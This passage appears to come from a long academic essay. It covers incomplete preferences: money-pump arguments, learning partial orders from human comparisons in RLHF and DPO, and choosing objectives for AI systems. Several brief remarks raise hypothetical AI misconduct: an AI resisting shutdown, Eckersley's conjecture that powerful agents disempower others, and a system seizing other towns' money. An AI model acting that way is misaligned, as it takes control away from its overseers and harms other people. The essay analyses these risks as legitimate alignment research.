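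A partial order can record that renting b and then c is better than renting a and then d, but only if it ranks two-year plans instead of single flats. If it does, the memory rule protects her too. Once she has rented a, she has turned down the plan of renting b and then c, so she can't choose d. Both representations can therefore prevent the loss.

### Is it rational to be guided by the past?

Gustafsson denies that rationality requires anything like the memory rule. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. When the traveller has y and the dealer offers her x, she can no longer get x+, and having given it up is a sunk cost. So the mistake must come earlier, when she swaps x+ for y. That swap can't lead to anything better than x+ and might lead to x, so she should keep x+ as a precaution.

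This precaution saves her from the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson shows that it makes her vulnerable to another. Suppose she has the plain trip to Australia, and the dealer makes her up to four offers in turn, stopping if she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps her trip.

1. Australia, for a fee of $10
2. Australia, for a fee of $20
3. South Africa, for no fee
4. South Africa, for a fee of $10

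There is a gap between Australia with no fee and South Africa with a $10 fee, so she might accept the fourth offer. If she refuses the third offer, she could end up with South Africa and a $10 fee, and she can't get anything better than South Africa with no fee. She would therefore accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between Australia with a $20 fee and South Africa with no fee, and she could choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up paying $20 for Australia, and she can't get anything better than Australia with a $10 fee. As a precaution, she must therefore accept the first offer, and she pays $10 for a trip she could have kept for nothing.

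The memory rule breaks this chain at the last offer. She has turned down South Africa without a fee, so she won't take it with one, and refusing the third offer is no longer a risk. She also wouldn't pay $20 for Australia after refusing to pay $10, so if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with one of the plain trips. Neither is worse than Australia with a $10 fee, and one is better, so precaution now means refusing the first offer.

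Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to stick to their plans whenever they didn't prefer to abandon them. But he thinks it isn't irrational to abandon a plan for something no worse than what the plan now offers. Thornley doesn't need such a requirement, because his question is whether capable AI systems would in fact lose in this way. An agent can follow the memory rule without being obliged to, and has good reason to, because the rule prevents losses and never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

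Both could be right, because an agent with incomplete values can lose if it ignores its past choices but can avoid losses if it remembers them. Gustafsson's objection also applies to a set of total orders. If the traveller follows an ordering today only because she picked it yesterday, her choice still depends on the past. If the ordering has become her preference, her preferences are no longer incomplete. Gustafsson argues that having to revise preferences to avoid exploitation counts against the original preferences.

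### Committing to a complete ranking in advance

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill those gaps in advance. They model the agent as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and a veto. Suppose a couple are going on the trip together. One partner ranks the trips x+ > x > y and the other ranks them y > x+ > x. The couple accept a swap only if both partners prefer it.

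In the single-sweetening pump, the first partner vetoes the swap from x to y. If the partners had y, the second would veto the swap from y to x+. So they keep x, although both prefer x+. They could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. They would then act together on the complete ranking x+ > y > x.

Whether both partners gain from the contract depends on which offers they expect. Suppose they have a 0.2 chance of starting with x and a 0.8 chance of starting with y. They will receive one offer, which is y if they have x and x+ if they have y. If both always give up their vetoes, the chance of ending up with y falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which is bad for the second partner. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If the second partner gives up the veto with probability 1/4, the chance of y stays at 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.8. The 0.2 chance of x becomes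 a 0.2 chance of x+, so both partners gain.

They argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. If there are no such options, as with the four flats, the gaps behave like ties and a utility function can represent the agent's choices. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that can make commitments will fill any gaps that lead to losses.

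Thornley replies that the argument assumes a myopic veto rule, which compares each offer only with what the agent has now. He proposes comparing whole sequences of trades instead, and ruling out any sequence that ends with something worse than another available one. The traveller would then swap x for y, because she could go on to x+. She would end up with either y or x+, so a contract would have no chance of x to remove. If she doesn't know that x+ is coming, she may miss it, but she won't learn from this that she should change her preferences.

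He accepts that a designer who foresees the offers might do well to complete a myopic agent's preferences, but whether this helps depends on the odds. Suppose the agent has to choose between x and y. Either choosing y would have led to x+, or choosing x would have led to y+ (South Africa with a bonus), with equal probability. If the agent chooses x with probability p, it misses a better version of what it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always one half. Committing the agent to either destination therefore doesn't change its chance of missing the better version.

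Wentworth answered that real agents plan ahead without knowing exactly which trades they will be able to make. Thornley replied that agents can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery and apply the same rule. This works only if the rule also covers the agent's own coin tosses. Suppose that, once the traveller has swapped x for y, there is an even chance that the dealer will offer her x+. Her values may permit her to keep x, and also to swap and then keep y even if the dealer offers x+. If she tosses a coin to decide between these two plans, she has an even chance of x or y. But if she always swapped and took x+ whenever the dealer offered it, she would have an even chance of x+ or y. This second lottery is better on every permissible utility function, so by the principle of stochastic dominance that Francis and Gustafsson defended in 2025, she ought to prefer it.

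So Wentworth and Lorell's gain can reappear even for someone who looks ahead, if she settles the gaps in her preferences by chance. To avoid this, she has to treat the coin toss as a plan of its own and reject it when another plan is better. She doesn't have to complete her preferences, because she may still choose to keep x for certain.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves a general result in Thornley's favour. Petersen's rule requires an agent to choose, from the plans that are acceptable now, one that was never previously worse than any of the others. An agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen. Its preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as they meet Suzumura's consistency condition.

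Wentworth objects that this merely completes the preferences sooner, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies that what matters is that several plans were permissible at the start. If a mule can't compare hay with water, we can predict where it will end up once it starts walking towards the hay, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. The two descriptions fit the same behaviour, and neither implies a loss. The difference matters to someone who wants the preferences to stay incomplete, for instance to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown.

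Petersen also considers agents that come across options they never anticipated, where the rule can force a choice between two unranked options. He proves that some choices always remain arbitrary, and that these choices involve at least as many options as there are groups of comparable options. But the proof assumes that if p is comparable with q, and q with r, then p is comparable with r. This holds for the traveller's three trips but not for the flats, since a and b are both comparable with c but not with each other. It would also fail for the trips if a large enough bonus could settle the choice between the two countries, as it usually could.

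Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap may have no reason to keep it. If someone gave the traveller a definite preference for x over y, she would choose x where she might otherwise have chosen y, and nothing in her present values gives her a reason to object.

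## Which representation can be learned from human comparisons?

Developers of language models learn much of what people value by showing them two answers to a prompt and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The rewards are scalar, so any two answers can be compared. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this assumes people's preferences are complete. If they are not, developers must somehow infer which answers are incomparable, or the set of permissible rankings, from people's choices.

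### Fitting a scalar reward

The usual way to connect rewards with choices is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If options i and j have rewards r(i) and r(j), the probability that someone chooses i over j is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99%. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers then use maximum likelihood to find the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

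Suppose the traveller answers each question 100 times and always has to pick a trip. She chooses Australia with the $100 bonus (x+) over plain Australia (x) 99 times. Her values leave South Africa (y) unranked against both, so she chooses it 50 times against each. The fitted rewards depend on which questions the developers include. With the reward of x set to 0, they are:

| Pairs compared | x+ | y | x |
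|---|---|---|---|
| x+ with x, and x with y | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| x+ with x, and x+ with y | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| All three pairs | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0 |

In the first row, the gap between x and y has become a tie. The model therefore predicts that she will choose x+ over y 99% of the time, when in fact she would do so half the time. A much smaller improvement has the same effect on a system that maximises reward. If she chose Australia with a $1 bonus over plain Australia only 60 times in 100, its reward would be 0.4, and the system would always pick it over South Africa. (RLHF usually also penalises large departures from the original language model, which softens this.)

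In the second row, y ties with x+ instead and easily beats x. The third row places y in the middle and fits none of the three frequencies, predicting 81% for x+ over x and 68% for x+ over y. No scalar reward can do better, because one that ties y with both Australian trips must also tie them with each other.

The same trouble arises without Bradley and Terry's formula. Nishimura and Ok look for the complete ranking closest to an incomplete one. They measure distance by counting, over all menus, the options that are maximal under one ranking but not the other. For the traveller, the closest is x+ ~ y > x, which is wrong only on the menu of x and y, where it rules out Australia. For the flats, the closest is a ~ b > c ~ d, which is right on every menu. If no two options are comparable, the closest complete ranking ties them all.

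When the comparisons come from many people, a single reward also has to combine their preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With enough data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. The ranking therefore depends on how common each alternative is. In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better, and raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two.

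Rankings based on real opinions can be just as sensitive to the mix of alternatives. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that a different mix could change the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top option in 136.

### Two populations that give the same answers

More data will not always help. Suppose half of a population ranks the flats abcd and the other half badc. In a second population, half rank them abdc and half bacd. Each annotator answers truthfully:

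| | abcd and badc | abdc and bacd |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing a over b | 50% | 50% |
| Share choosing c over d | 50% | 50% |
| Share choosing a or b over c or d | 100% | 100% |
| Share choosing c over d, among those who choose a over b | 100% | 0% |

The first three rows cover all six pairs of flats. If developers don't know which answers came from the same person, these frequencies are all they can learn from pairwise comparisons, however many they collect. So they can't tell the two populations apart, and a population that uses all four rankings equally often would give the same frequencies too. Random errors don't help if the error rate for each pair is the same whichever flat people rank higher.

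Larger menus don't distinguish the two populations either. If a or b is available, both populations choose between those two in the same proportions, and otherwise they choose between c and d in the same proportions. Even complete rankings of any three flats don't distinguish them. For a, b and c, both give abc and bac equally often, and their rankings of any other three flats match in the same way.

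Economists call this an identification problem. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Peter Fishburn with showing in 1998 that choice frequencies generally don't determine how preferences are distributed in a population. It also cites a 2024 result by Suleymanov that each set of such frequencies fits exactly one distribution of a certain restricted kind. Choosing that distribution would give developers a unique answer, but the restriction would determine how the gaps are linked, rather than the data.

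Linking answers by annotator solves the problem for the flats, as the last row of the table shows. It is enough for some annotators to compare both a with b and c with d. A full ranking of the four flats would also work.

Questions about lotteries can also distinguish the two populations. With the utilities used earlier for these rankings, everyone in the first population, but only half of the second, prefers a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of d to an even chance of b or c. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* cites a 2006 proof by Gul and Pesendorfer that choice frequencies over lotteries determine the distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility. Without that assumption, different distributions can produce the same frequencies, and *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) recommends recording each person's choices from several menus together.

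*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a similar limit for the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half of the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Any comparison between a long and a short answer then splits evenly, however strongly the annotators feel, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

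Their remedy is to ask each annotator for the best of three answers. If nobody cares about length, people choose the short, medium and long answers equally often. If some strongly prefer short answers and others strongly prefer long ones, hardly anyone chooses the medium one. These choices determine the whole distribution of weights under a linear model, in which rewards are weighted sums of known features, provided the options vary enough.

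This is consistent with the result for the flats, where even rankings of three options are not enough. A linear model with one weight for condition and one for location gives location the same importance in good and poor flats, which rules out the rankings abdc and bacd. The link between preferences over good flats and preferences over poor ones is therefore an assumption of the model, and it could not have been learned from the data.

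### What each kind of answer reveals

Most preference datasets don't let annotators decline to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this can make a fully rational person look irrational, because someone forced to rank incomparable options may answer inconsistently. Other formats preserve more of what people think:

| Answer format | What it adds | What it leaves open |
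|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, anonymous | How often people choose each option | Why they disagree |
| "No preference" allowed | How often people decline to rank a pair | Whether the pair is a tie or a gap |
| "Equal" and "cannot compare" as separate answers | Ties and gaps, and so a preorder | Which preferences are permissible, and how gaps are linked |
| Same question twice, same annotator | How stable each answer is | How different pairs are linked |
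| Different questions, same annotator | Links between those pairs | Links with pairs that the annotator did not see |
| Best of three | Whether a compromise ever comes first | Links between separate pairs, as with the flats |
| Full ranking | Each annotator's links between all pairs | Rankings that are permissible but that nobody gave |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what three of these formats reveal. They describe the answers to a single question with three numbers:

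- μ is the overall lean towards one option, from −1 to 1.
- τ is persistent disagreement, meaning how much the average answer varies from one annotator to another.
- α is the share of cases in which the annotator's real response is neither option.

In their model, an annotator who has to choose in such a case tosses a fair coin. Anonymous forced choices determine μ but not α or τ, which can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, an even split means that μ is 0, but it could arise because everyone answers at random, because half the annotators firmly favour each option (τ = 1), or because nobody has a preference and everyone tosses a coin (α = 1).

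We can learn τ by asking the same annotators again. The rate at which different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which annotators disagree with their own earlier answers, equals τ/2. If these rates are 40% and 10%, τ is 0.6. We can learn α by allowing annotators to abstain.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated questions that each called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking for more information. Forced choices alone did little better than guessing at identifying the right action. Repeated questions identified where to personalise, and abstentions identified where to ask for more information, but only the two together reliably identified all three actions. The simulations follow the theory's assumptions, so they don't show how real annotators behave. People may remember their first answer, for instance, which would make their disagreements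 look more persistent than they are.

The three numbers would not separate the two populations of flat-hunters either. Both populations have μ = 0, τ = 1 and α = 0 for a against b and for c against d. The link between the gaps involves both questions, so asking just one of them twice does not reveal it.

### The small-improvement question

In Saravanan and colleagues' model, α counts ties, refusals and "cannot compare" together. Developers can often separate indifference from indecision, a distinction the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok studied in 2006, by asking one more question based on the small-improvement argument. Suppose the traveller answers "no preference" between plain Australia and South Africa. Developers can then add the bonus to Australia and ask again. If she was indifferent, she should now choose Australia, but if she was undecided, she may still have no preference.

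The bonus has to be large enough for her to prefer Australia with it to Australia without it, but too small to outweigh a real preference for South Africa. If she chooses Australia with a $100 bonus over South Africa, the plain trips could be tied, or she could slightly prefer South Africa, by an amount that $100 outweighs but $20 would not. The test also needs a slightly improved version of one option. The four flats include no such version of flat a, so developers would have to invent one, perhaps the same flat at a slightly lower rent.

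With forced choices, the same test compares how often each option is chosen. Someone who is indifferent between x and y should choose x+ over y about as often as she chooses x+ over x. If she is undecided, her choices between x+ and y may stay close to even. The choices must all come from one person, because a divided group can look like a single undecided person. If half the group strongly prefers one country and half strongly prefers the other, a $100 bonus would change few choices, and the totals would stay close to even.

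The test can't exclude the ignorance view either, because that view predicts the same answers.

### Noise, different people and latitude

An even split can have several causes. A review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that annotators may differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some of the annotators' answers reflect no preference. Saravanan and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which found that annotators often disagree because the task is underspecified or because they favour different response styles, not only because of errors.

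For the representation of incomplete values, the most important distinction is between noise, differences between people, and latitude within one person's values. Latitude means that her values permit more than one ranking. Suppose that answers about x and y split evenly:

| Source of the split | If the same person answers again | If x gains a noticeable $100 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a tie | The answer often changes | x+ usually wins |
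| People with firm, opposite preferences | The answer stays the same | The group stays divided |
| Latitude, with a permissible ordering picked afresh each time | The answer often changes | Answers stay divided |
| Latitude, with one ordering picked and kept | The answer stays the same | The group stays divided |

The second and fourth rows are the same because a traveller who settles on y > x+ > x and keeps to it gives the same answers as someone whose values require that ranking. Keeping to one ranking protects her from money pumps, but it also means that more comparisons of the same kind won't reveal her latitude, which lies in the rankings she could have used but didn't. Developers would have to ask her a different kind of question, such as whether it would be a mistake to prefer the other trip.

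Developers can mistake disagreement between people for incomplete values. If they collect a full ranking from each of a thousand people, they learn which rankings those people hold. Treating these as the set of permissible rankings assumes that none of the thousand is mistaken and that every permissible ranking has at least one supporter among them. The thousand people might instead each have complete values and disagree with one another.

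Response times help with a different part of the problem, which is measuring how strong preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answers. Stronger preferences lead to faster answers, so an evenly split group with firm views should answer faster than an evenly split group that hardly cares. The paper shows that if everyone has the same boundary, choices and response times together determine the population's average preference, even when the answers are anonymous, whereas choices alone do not. In practice the boundary varies because some people are more cautious than others, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Timing each answer separately also doesn't show which answers about a and b belong with which answers about c and d.

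### Learning several rewards

One way to learn a set of rankings is to train several reward models. Developers often fit an ensemble of models to the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This disagreement mostly reflects a shortage of data. If the traveller's answers about x and y split evenly and the models all fit them well, they will all give x and y equal scores.

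Chidambaram and colleagues instead divide annotators into types. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of a language model and repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable it is that they belong to each type, given all their answers.
2. Retrain each copy on everyone's answers, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, with rankings abcd and badc, and annotators give the wrong answer 10% of the time. One annotator chooses a over b and c over d. The first type gives both answers with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.01, so this annotator has about a 99% chance of being the first type. The calculation requires both answers to come from the same person.

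This produces a separate language model for each type, which is close to a set of rankings. The developers have to choose the number of types, though they can compare several numbers. If they need a single model, they can then look for one that minimizes the largest loss to any type. Chidambaram and colleagues also report better experimental results with choices among three answers than with pairwise choices.

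Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2023, learns a distribution of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single reward, so it can show that people disagree about an answer. But like Gert's intervals, separate distributions don't record which rewards go together. If abcd and badc have the utilities used earlier, flats a and b are each worth 2 or 3, and c and d are each worth 0 or 1. The orders abdc and bacd give the same values, so separate distributions don't distinguish this pair from the first.

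Shirali and colleagues use linked answers for a more limited purpose, which is to learn one policy that maximises the average reward across types of people. They prove that anonymous comparisons can't identify even the ranking by average reward. They therefore use pairs of answers from the same annotator to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and use this estimate to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, while the correction moved the policy towards the options with the highest average reward.

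They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for the policy. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every example on which the types disagree. Those are the examples that contain information about gaps. As an alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type and then averaging them. Leaving out the averaging would give a set of rewards.

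### Learning a partial order directly

Allowing ties does not by itself allow gaps. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) and *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) both extend the Bradley-Terry model so that annotators can call two answers equal. The first had no human-labelled ties to train on because they are expensive to collect. These models treat a tie as evidence that two rewards are close. If the traveller has to record her gaps as ties, the model has to give y a reward close to those of both x and x+, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

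A method can accept partial orders as input and still learn a complete ranking. LEOPARD, from *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), treats all human feedback as partial orderings of what a system did, then looks for one reward function that agrees with all of them. When it succeeds, that function gives a complete ranking that keeps every comparison and fills the gaps arbitrarily.

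Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, try to learn the gaps themselves. Their annotators can give four answers, which they take from Eliaz and Ok: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. Each option has d rewards, one for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. The model compares two options by the d differences between their rewards and gives each answer a score:

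- "First is better" scores half the sum of the differences.
- "Second is better" scores minus that amount.
- "Equal" scores a constant, α (unrelated to Saravanan and colleagues' α).
- "Incomparable" scores γ√d times the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant, β.

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. With two objectives and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, for example:

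| Differences | First | Second | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

A scalar reward would treat the last two rows alike, because the differences sum to zero in both.

Letting people answer "incomparable" makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss for every answer. With a convex loss, any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. Without one, training can get stuck on a worse solution. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. They have a method that finds the best solution for two objectives, but not for three.

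Even exact knowledge of the answer probabilities doesn't always determine the rewards. With two objectives, it determines them up to the usual shifts, swapping the objectives, and rescaling the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards generally fit equally well. The sum of the rewards is always recoverable, but it is a single scalar reward. Drago and colleagues give guarantees about policies trained on these rewards, but the guarantees weaken at three objectives and are vacuous beyond that. The researchers illustrate the theory in a small grid world and don't test it on human answers.

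They also assume that the number of objectives is known. If it isn't, finding the smallest number that fits a given partial order means finding the order's dimension.

Each objective gives a ranking, so the method produces something that looks like a set of total orders. For the flats, the two objectives could rank them abcd and badc, or abdc and bacd, and either pair of rankings gives the right partial order. Annotators who made no mistakes would label every pair of flats the same way in both cases. One pair of rankings can still fit the labels better, because the model predicts that people will call a and c incomparable more often when a scores above c by different amounts on the two objectives. Any conclusion about how the gaps are linked would then depend on how often people mislabel a pair of flats that their values do rank.

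## Which representation should an AI system's objective use?

People usually choose from a few options, but an AI system may search through millions of plans for the one that best satisfies its objective. Any judgement that developers put into the objective without good reason can then determine which plan the system chooses.

### What strong optimisation does to each target

Suppose a town council asks an AI system to divide $10 million between parks and libraries. Let p and l be the millions of dollars spent on parks and libraries respectively. The council's values permit two utility functions: 0.4p + 0.6l, which favours libraries, and 0.6p + 0.4l, which favours parks.

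| Plan | Score if libraries count more | Score if parks count more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for parks | 4 | 6 |
| 5 for each | 5 | 5 |
| 10 for libraries | 6 | 4 |
| 4 for each, with 2 wasted | 4 | 4 |

Both functions rank the even split above the wasteful plan. They disagree about any two plans that spend the whole budget in different ways.

To get a scalar reward, the developers have to choose one pair of weights. Suppose they choose 0.51 for parks and 0.49 for libraries. The even split then scores 5.0 and spending everything on parks scores 5.1, so the system builds no libraries. Nothing in the council's values supports giving parks the slightly larger weight, but that choice decides where all the money goes. In one town the result is permissible, since it comes first on one of the council's functions. But if a thousand councils with the same values use the system, none of their towns gets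 a new library. An impermissible ranking can do more damage, as when the extension abdc led the flat-hunter to a two-year plan that was worse on both of her functions.

The damage depends on the shape of the trade-off. If each extra million does less good than the last, which we can model by replacing p and l with their square roots, the same tilt moves the best split only to about 5.2 million for parks and 4.8 million for libraries.

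With the council's partial order as the objective, the system can't choose a plan that wastes money, because some other plan would be better. But every plan that spends the whole budget is maximal, so the partial order doesn't determine which of them the system picks. That might depend on the order in which the system considers plans, or on a habit left over from training. If the system always picks the maximal plan that is easiest to write up, ease of writing up becomes its objective for everything the council left open. The more the permissible orderings conflict, the more the system's choices depend on that hidden objective.

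If the system instead uses the set of two functions and looks for weakly optimal plans, it can spend everything on parks or everything on libraries, but it can't choose the even split, because that maximizes neither function. With square roots, the two permitted plans are less extreme. They split the budget about 6.9 to 3.1, one in favor of parks and the other in favor of libraries.

A set also makes errors more dangerous under either rule. Suppose developers train ten reward models and one mistakenly gives a worthless plan the highest score. That plan is weakly optimal because one model ranks it first, and it is maximal because no plan beats it on all ten. A system that searches widely is likely to find such plans. Developers can guard against this by naming a default, such as last year's budget, and letting the system depart from it only for a plan that every model ranks higher. One inflated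 score isn't enough to pass this test, which needs only the partial order. However, the system will often keep the default, and a bad plan can still pass if all ten models share the same error.

Developers could also combine the functions. A worst-case rule picks the plan whose lowest score is highest, which is the even split. An averaging rule with equal weights gives every plan that wastes nothing a score of 5, and slightly unequal weights bring back the tilt. Both rules give each plan a single number, so any two plans can be compared.

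Both rules also need information that a set of total orders lacks. Averaging needs a weight for each function, and both rules need a common scale. Multiplying the second function by ten doesn't change how it ranks plans or lotteries. But the worst-case rule now selects the plan that spends everything on libraries, because the lowest score always comes from the first function, while the equal average selects the plan that spends everything on parks. Anyone who uses either rule has to justify the scale as well as the set.

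### Earlier arguments against complete objectives

Eckersley (2019) argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have completely ordered objectives. He started from theorems in population ethics showing that several plausible principles together produce a cycle. In the simplest form, one principle requires p to be better than q, another q better than r, and a third r better than p, so no total order can satisfy all three.

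Eckersley considered two solutions. One is a partial order that leaves some of the required comparisons open. It must leave at least two open, because if it kept p > q and q > r, transitivity would give p > r and contradict the third principle. The other is a probability distribution over total orders. He proved that if n principles form a cycle, at least one of them fails with probability 1/n or more. The three rankings that make majority rule cycle, p > q > r, q > r > p and r > p > q, reach this minimum when they are equally likely, since each principle fails in one of the three. Their intersection is empty, so keeping only that partial order would lose the fact that each principle holds in most of the rankings.

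The distribution is also easier to act on. With a partial order, Eckersley's agent may be unable to rank some options, and he lists several things it could then do, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and doing more research. With probabilities, it can take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human. But his probabilities can express uncertainty about which total order is correct, whereas on Rabinowicz's account several orderings can be permissible even without any uncertainty.

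He ended with two conjectures, which he did not prove. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Gaps alone give little support to the second, because different orderings can all rank having more power higher. The council's two functions rank parks and libraries differently, but a larger budget allows a better plan under both. A system guided by their intersection could therefore have a reason to seize money from other towns even if it never decided what to build.

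In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues treated a partial order over policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation, as one way to specify a task. They proved that a reward given to an agent step by step can't reproduce every such order. The flats give a simple example. Suppose someone rents a or b in the first year and c or d in the second, and would rather have quiet in both years or the centre in both years than one of each. The two consistent plans have total rewards of r(a) + r(c) and r(b) + r(d), and the two mixed plans have r(a) + r(d) and r(b) + r(c). Both pairs of totals have the same sum, so the consistent plans can't both score higher than the mixed ones.

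This failure occurs because the reward scores one year at a time, not because the ranking has gaps. A complete ranking of the four plans with the consistent ones on top would fail in the same way. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists, so a developer can start from a partial order over policies and check whether an ordinary reward is enough.

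### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't identify incommensurable options, because developers build them to optimise. When there are several objectives, developers usually either combine them into a weighted sum, which ranks every pair of options, or compute the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another.

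The allocation of donated livers involves both representations. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for deciding how far a liver should travel. Each policy ranks the patients completely once its parameters are fixed. The researchers then plotted the policies' results for deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left the choice among the undominated policies to people.

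The Pareto front can't identify hard choices either, because two options can both be on it when one is clearly better or when the chooser is indifferent between them. If the objectives are saving lives and eating cake, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on the front, but nobody would find it hard to choose between them. Three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges are also both on the front, whether a shopper is indifferent between them or unable to rank them.

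This is a good objection to comparing options one objective at a time, as Sen's dominance ordering does, but not to partial orders in general. The flat-hunter's partial order already includes a judgement that condition matters more than location, and someone's partial order could also rank preventing genocide above cake. A preorder can also distinguish the indifferent shopper from the torn one. But the developers would have to supply those judgements, since they can't infer them from the front.

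Wang describes three problems for alignment:

- **Blockage.** If there is no exact exchange rate between values such as efficiency and fairness, no single set of weights is correct. Experts could agree completely that a choice is hard, and the system would still be unable to represent what they agree on.
- **Untrustworthiness.** Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. We would distrust someone who found that choice easy, and we may distrust a machine for the same reason.
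- **Unreliability.** If a traveller chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, she may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking. A system trained on her choices can't tell which.

The first is the most serious for the choice of representation, because it would remain even if developers had perfect data and nobody disagreed. The second is weaker because, as Wang acknowledges, people have long let ordinary software make decisions even though it doesn't recognise hard choices. AI agents, however, do more general work with less supervision. A chatbot can also describe a choice as hard while its training depends on a scalar reward, so its description is poor evidence about the objective.

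Changing the source of the objective doesn't remove the first problem. In Wang's summary, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles instead of people's preferences. Wang replies that those norms can also conflict with no exchange rate between them. For example, a norm for a medical assistant might require both candour and kindness but leave open how to weigh them.

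### An ensemble of rewards

Wang's proposed solution uses Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of permissible orderings to members of a jury. The agent has several scalar reward models, each with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models disagree, the choice is hard.

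If the agent uses the council's two functions as its models, it finds the choice between all parks and all libraries hard. It also passes the small-improvement test. An extra $1 million for parks raises the all-parks plan's scores to 4.4 and 6.6, against 6 and 4 for the all-libraries plan, so the models still rank the plans differently, as they would for any bonus below $5 million.

Like any set of complete rankings, however, the ensemble can't distinguish parity from incomparability. Each model would score how much admiration Newton and Mother Teresa deserve, and the models would rank the two differently, even if no ranking of them is permissible.

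An ensemble of models with varied weights also has trouble with ties. A shopper might be indifferent between two apples and three oranges. A model with that exchange rate ranks the two bundles equally, but any other model ranks one above the other, so the ensemble treats the choice as hard. Only options that score the same on every objective are sure to come out equal. Whether treating the shopper's choice as hard is a mistake depends on whether other exchange rates are permissible for her.

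One way to fix the first problem is to let each model leave some pairs of options uncompared. The ensemble is then a set of partial orders, which can represent both relations, but its members are no longer ordinary reward models.

Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that one correct set of weights lies somewhere in a known range. The two approaches can agree about every pair of options, since adding the weights in between doesn't change which comparisons are unanimous. They differ in whether the agent should seek more information, which may help if it is uncertain about the correct weights but won't help if several sets of weights are equally correct.

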